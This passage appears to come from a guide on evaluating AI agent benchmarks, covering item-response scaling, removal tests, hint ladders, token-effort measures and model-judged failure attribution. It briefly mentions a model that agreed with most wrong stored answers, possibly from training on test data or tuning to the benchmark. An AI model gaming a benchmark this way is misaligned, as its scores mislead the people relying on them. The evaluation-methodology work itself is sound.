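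Anchors can also be broken. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the results of 114 models to look for wrong stored answers in multiple-choice and preference tests. Their method tests whether stronger models are more or less likely to agree with the stored answer. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong stored answer, according to labels that a language model had helped produce. Few agent benchmarks have results from that many models, but counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the stored answer did almost as well, at 91.5%. The equivalent check for agent benchmarks is to read any anchor that the strongest models fail, particularly if weaker ones pass.

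Land and Bikel also found a model that agreed with 78% of the wrong answers, while similar models agreed with 38%. The model may have been trained on the test data or tuned to the benchmark. An agent that passes an anchor whose reference solution is wrong is suspect for the same reasons.

A single scale also fails when the new tasks test a different skill. The Rasch model assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every task. If Ana's new tasks increasingly involve reading damaged receipts, a later model may book flights better than its predecessor but read receipts no better. Its score on the anchors would rise to 90% while its score on the new tasks stayed at 50%. Yang and colleagues found a milder case of this. Three language-model agents scored 12 points above the scale's prediction on open-ended robot tasks and 9 points below it on long ones, while the other programs' average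 differences were under 1 point.

Modelling agents with a single ability can give worse estimates than not modelling ability at all. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimated an evolving agent's full score from a subset of tasks. With 50 tasks, the average error was 6.5 points for a Rasch-based method (which assumes one ability), 4.4 for random sampling, and 2.8 for a method that allowed for several abilities. The Rasch-based method became more accurate than random sampling only at around 100 tasks.

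A simple way to check whether one scale fits is to calculate the shift in difficulty separately for each model. If it does fit, the shifts should agree apart from noise. Based on the published scores, TASTE's hardened AppWorld tasks are 1.25 to 1.66 logits harder than its base tasks for all four models, which is close agreement for sets of fifty. With the 24 original AppWorld tasks as the anchors, the shifts are 1.71, 1.10 and 0.93 logits for three of the models and −0.50 for DeepSeek-3.1, so the hardened tasks look easier than the originals for that model. Each of these shifts has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the negative one. The original tasks probably include a demand that DeepSeek-3.1 handles badly and that the new tasks lack. In a case like this, the team should report a separate score for the new tasks instead of placing them on the old scale.

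## Testing whether failures come from the added demand

A valid variant can lower scores under an unchanged evaluation method, even for held-out models, for a reason its author didn't intend. For example, adding a decoy flight to Ana's task is meant to test whether the agent checks for free seats, but agents might fail because the search results are longer or because the simulated user insists on the earlier flight.

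### Removing the demand

The most direct test is to remove the added element, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the agent's success rate recovers. Suppose a generator added the 13:00 flight with no economy seats, but also rewrote Ana's instruction and added several unrelated flights. The results below are invented and assume 40 fresh runs of one agent on each version.

| Version | Passes out of 40 |
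|---|---|
| Seed task | 36 |
| Full variant | 22 |
| Variant without the 13:00 flight | 35 |
| Variant with that flight moved to 09:00 | 34 |

Without the decoy, the agent does almost as well as on the seed task, so the new wording and the unrelated flights have little effect. In the last row, which is a control, the extra flight is still in the search results and still has no economy seats, but the agent can rule it out by its departure time. Success returns there too, so the longer list doesn't cause the failures. The agent fails when a flight meets every requirement except having economy seats available.

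If removing the decoy had left the score at 22, the cause would have been something else in the variant, perhaps the wording. A partial recovery, to 29 for example, would have suggested several causes, or a decoy that causes failures only in combination with the new wording. The gap between 22 and 35 passes is more than three standard errors. With ten runs per version, the same difference in pass rates would be less than two standard errors.

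Removing the decoy shows that it matters, but not why. Perhaps the agent offers the 13:00 flight, the booking tool rejects it, and the user simulator ends the conversation before the agent can suggest another. Removing the decoy would also hide that fault in the simulator.

Removing the added demand can also reveal that an agent passed for the wrong reason. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studies questions with a hidden condition. A well-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the hidden condition is that the car has to be there. Removing the condition should have made the questions easier, but seven of 14 models became 13 to 29 points less accurate. These models had tended to give the cautious answer whether or not the condition applied.

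The airline task needs a counterpart for the same reason that Ana's bags need two budgets. If Ana asks for the earliest direct flight after noon, the agent should choose the 13:00 flight if it has seats and the 14:00 flight if the 13:00 is full.

### Changing one demand at a time

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from two versions to families of several related tasks for software repair. It is a different project from CUA-SEE. Its 105 tasks cover websites, games, mobile apps and DevOps (running software services). Agents can edit the code and use the running program through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

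A language model writes each task, people review it, and automatic tests confirm that the faulty program fails and the reference repair passes. Agents then attempt the task. If they fail and reviewers attribute the failure to the agents, the model writes a simpler version that isolates the difficult step. If they succeed, it writes a harder one. Each new version changes one declared demand, such as how deeply objects are nested in a drawing, but keeps the same program and required behaviour, and it must pass the same checks as the original. An agent's limit should lie between a version it passes and one it fails.

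The largest family has nine versions of a scheduling chart in a mobile app. No agent solved any of them on its first attempt, except possibly Grok-4.6, which solved one of two tasks, but its records don't show which. In one failed repair, GPT-6 Astra read the start dates and durations correctly but got two dependencies and one delay wrong. These errors are consistent with the intended demand, which is reading a dense chart. But agents fail this family too consistently for it to show how dense a chart they can read, so it needs an easier chart.

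The family also has a large effect on the mobile score. On its first attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 mobile tasks outside this family and none of the 9 in it, for a score of 55%. Giving each of the 12 mobile families equal weight would raise that to 92%. Closely related variants are useful for diagnosis, but they can dominate an average.

Wang and colleagues also compared agents that could see and use the running program with agents that had only the code and command line. They grouped tasks by whether all the requirements are in the instruction or readable code, or some appear only in other material, such as a drawing shown in the app. The table gives average success rates for eight models.

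| Tasks | Number | Code only (%) | Code and screen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, requirements in text | 22 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Web, some requirements elsewhere | 14 | 8.9 | 50.9 |
| Games, requirements in text | 20 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Games, some requirements elsewhere | 9 | 2.8 | 26.4 |
| DevOps, some requirements elsewhere | 20 | 0.6 | 48.8 |
| Mobile, some requirements elsewhere | 20 | 0.6 | 39.4 |

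The screen helped agents a lot when it contained part of the specification. Without the screen, agents usually lacked information they needed for those tasks, so their low scores there don't measure how well they write code.

A scoring rule makes the equal averages on the other web tasks harder to interpret. A web run with screen access counted as a success only if the agent had looked at screenshots and kept to the permitted tools. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly repaired 50% of all the web tasks in this condition, but all of those runs failed the extra check, so its score was 0%. Across the eight models, the check lowered the average web score by about 12 points with screen access and by less than one point without it. The table may therefore understate the benefit of seeing the program.

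### Keeping the demand and changing the rest

A test can also keep the suspected cause and change its surroundings, rather than remove it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain a failed run, then write "sibling" tasks that keep the proposed trigger but change the subject, data or output format. If Ana's agent failed because it doesn't check availability, a sibling might involve a shop customer whose best match is out of stock. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether it makes the same mistake.

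Of 94 explanations tested on at least three siblings, 20 recurred in at least two-thirds of them, 26 recurred less often, and 48 never recurred. Those 48 were plausible but either wrong or specific to one task, unless the siblings didn't preserve the real trigger. Because of that possibility, non-recurrence is weaker evidence than recurrence. Even so, a team shouldn't label a variant "tests availability checking" just because a model generated that explanation for one failed run.

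### Giving increasing amounts of help

A hint ladder gives an agent fixed, increasing amounts of help while the task, model, harness, verifier and budget stay the same. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose one for Terminal-Bench, with the hints written in advance, but haven't run it. For Ana's task, it might look like this:

| Help given to the agent | Likely problem if success first returns here |
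|---|---|
| "Some flights in the results can't be booked" | The agent can check seats but doesn't think to |
| "Check the free economy seats before offering a flight" | It doesn't know what to check |
| "The 13:00 flight has no economy seats" | It can't find or read the seat numbers |
| "Book the 14:00 flight with the Visa card" | It has trouble with another choice, such as the card |
| No hint is enough | The fault may lie in carrying out the booking, the conversation or the verifier |

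Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest that if a small hint reliably leads to success, the original failure may have come from missing context. That depends on whether the agent could have found the information itself. For example, the agent can look up the number of free seats, so needing a reminder is a real weakness. Each hint should therefore come with a note of where the agent could have found the information, because if there is no such source, the task is defective.

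Hints also need controls, because any added text may change an agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues, in their study of hidden conditions, gave six models hints at five increasing levels of help and compared each hint with three kinds of matched neutral text. Accuracy rose with every level, while the neutral text changed it by at most 4 points. The study used single questions without tools, but the same control would work for an agent.

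Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with agents. In *ORACLE-SWE*, they gave coding agents up to five kinds of correct information. The table shows average success on bug-fixing tasks when agents received one kind at a time.

| Information provided | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2 |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2 |
| Where to edit the code | 37.1 |
| Which functions to use | 37.7 |
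| The chain of calls around the fault | 39.8 |
| Tests that reproduce the bug | 67.3 |

With all five, the success rate was at least 97% in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark the team tried. The agents could therefore usually write the fix once they had the right information, and finding it was most of the difficulty.

The reproduction tests may have helped so much because agents struggle to work out what a bug report implies, or because the report leaves out something the tests require. Replacing the test code with a plain-language summary of the requirements reduced the gain by only 4%, which is consistent with both explanations. The team favours the first, because tests written by a stronger model that hadn't seen the originals also helped more than any other kind of information. But many tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, one of the benchmarks used here, had unstated requirements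 before the benchmark was repaired, so some of the gain probably came from the tests supplying those requirements.

Hints don't always raise an agent's score. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent the main idea behind a published machine-learning method. On one task, the agent with the hint completed only five of ten sub-tasks before time ran out and scored 0.89, while the best run without the hint scored 0.90. This suggests that the bottleneck was carrying out the idea, though it is a single run. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), hints containing the true solution raised scores on tasks about designing training objectives but lowered them on data preparation tasks, where agents tried to copy the solution and made coding mistakes.

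### Measuring effort

When agents sometimes pass a task, the number of output tokens in their successful runs may reveal more about its difficulty than the pass rate alone. For each of 346 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 records, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found the successful run with the fewest output tokens. The median was 24,829 tokens for the 217 tasks that agents passed less often and 12,388 for the 129 that they passed more often. The AUC was 0.750, meaning that a random task from the less often passed group has a 75% chance of having a higher token count than a random task from the other group.

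The method may account for part of this difference. A task with many successful runs has more chances to include one that uses unusually few tokens. If successful runs on every task used between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, with all values equally likely, the lowest count among nine runs would average 14,000 tokens, while a single run would average 30,000. Comparing the same number of successful runs per task would remove this effect.

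Token counts also reflect how wordy a model is. In CUA-SWE, GPT-6 Astra averaged 46 responses per task and 146 output tokens per response, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 51 responses per task and 617 output tokens per response. A task could look four times as demanding just because Fable solved it. Harnesses also affect the count through retries and the number of requests they make. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe their result as observational.

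Effort is more informative when the same model attempts both the seed task and its variant in the same harness. Even then, if the variant asked the agent to summarise every flight for Ana, the agent would use more tokens without having to make a harder decision.

### Finding the step where runs fail

Run records can confirm a cause that a removal test suggests. In the invented example, the agent failed the full variant 18 times. If it tried to book the 13:00 flight in 14 of those runs, the decoy is a convincing cause, but if it did so in only two, most of the failures have another cause. A short program can count these attempts because each tool call names the flight.

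Many failures leave no such clear trace, so teams ask language models to find the faulty step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on 311 text-game runs in which researchers had caused an error at a known step. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found that step in 56% to 59% of runs. On 55 natural failures from another collection, GPT-4.1 matched the labelled step 54.5% of the time.

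Judges trained on the text-game labels did much better, finding at least 99.7% of the errors, but they had learned to look for where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which was almost always at the faulty step. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after that step, the trained judges lost 31 to 99 points.

Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled 289 runs by teams of agents, and their answers differed in up to about 60% of cases. If an early search was poor and a later calculation relied on it, either step is a reasonable answer. A judge that misses the single stored label may therefore still be useful. The paper also found that sampling a model several times recovered many of the experts' different answers.

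Agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. The Terminal-Bench audit's panel of model judges was unanimous on 48 of the 53 disputed runs but matched the human label on 41. In *ReCast* (2026), three models looked for the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers all agreed on 766 runs, and 384 needed manual review.

Model judges can also miss a large effect with a known cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared 1,085 pairs of attempts that differed only in whether the software changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a wrong value. The change raised the error rate by 22.0 points according to a program that checked the calls and answers, but by only 2.5 points according to a panel of three model judges. The judges had only vague reference answers and most of the models were old, so better judges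 might come closer. But a removal test should still use the verifier's results, with model judges suggesting explanations to test.

### When any obstacle counts

Someone deploying an agent could object that the reason for a failure doesn't matter, because real airlines have full flights, poor documentation and customers who change their minds, and an agent that can't cope with these isn't ready to be deployed.

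This is a good argument if the benchmark is meant to predict performance in that workplace, but the obstacles should then appear about as often as they do there. Putting a decoy flight in every variant would be misleading even though each decoy is realistic. The argument is poor if the benchmark is meant to measure a particular ability. If a planning score falls because agents misread a tool description, a developer may spend months trying to improve planning when the problem lies elsewhere. Neither kind of benchmark should count failures on tasks that lack necessary information.

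Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ask benchmark publishers to state which ability they are measuring and why progress on it matters. The ability being measured can change whether a run should count as a success. Claude Sonnet 5's correct web repairs scored zero in CUA-SWE, which studies how agents use what they see on screen, but a customer who only wanted the website fixed would have counted them as successes.
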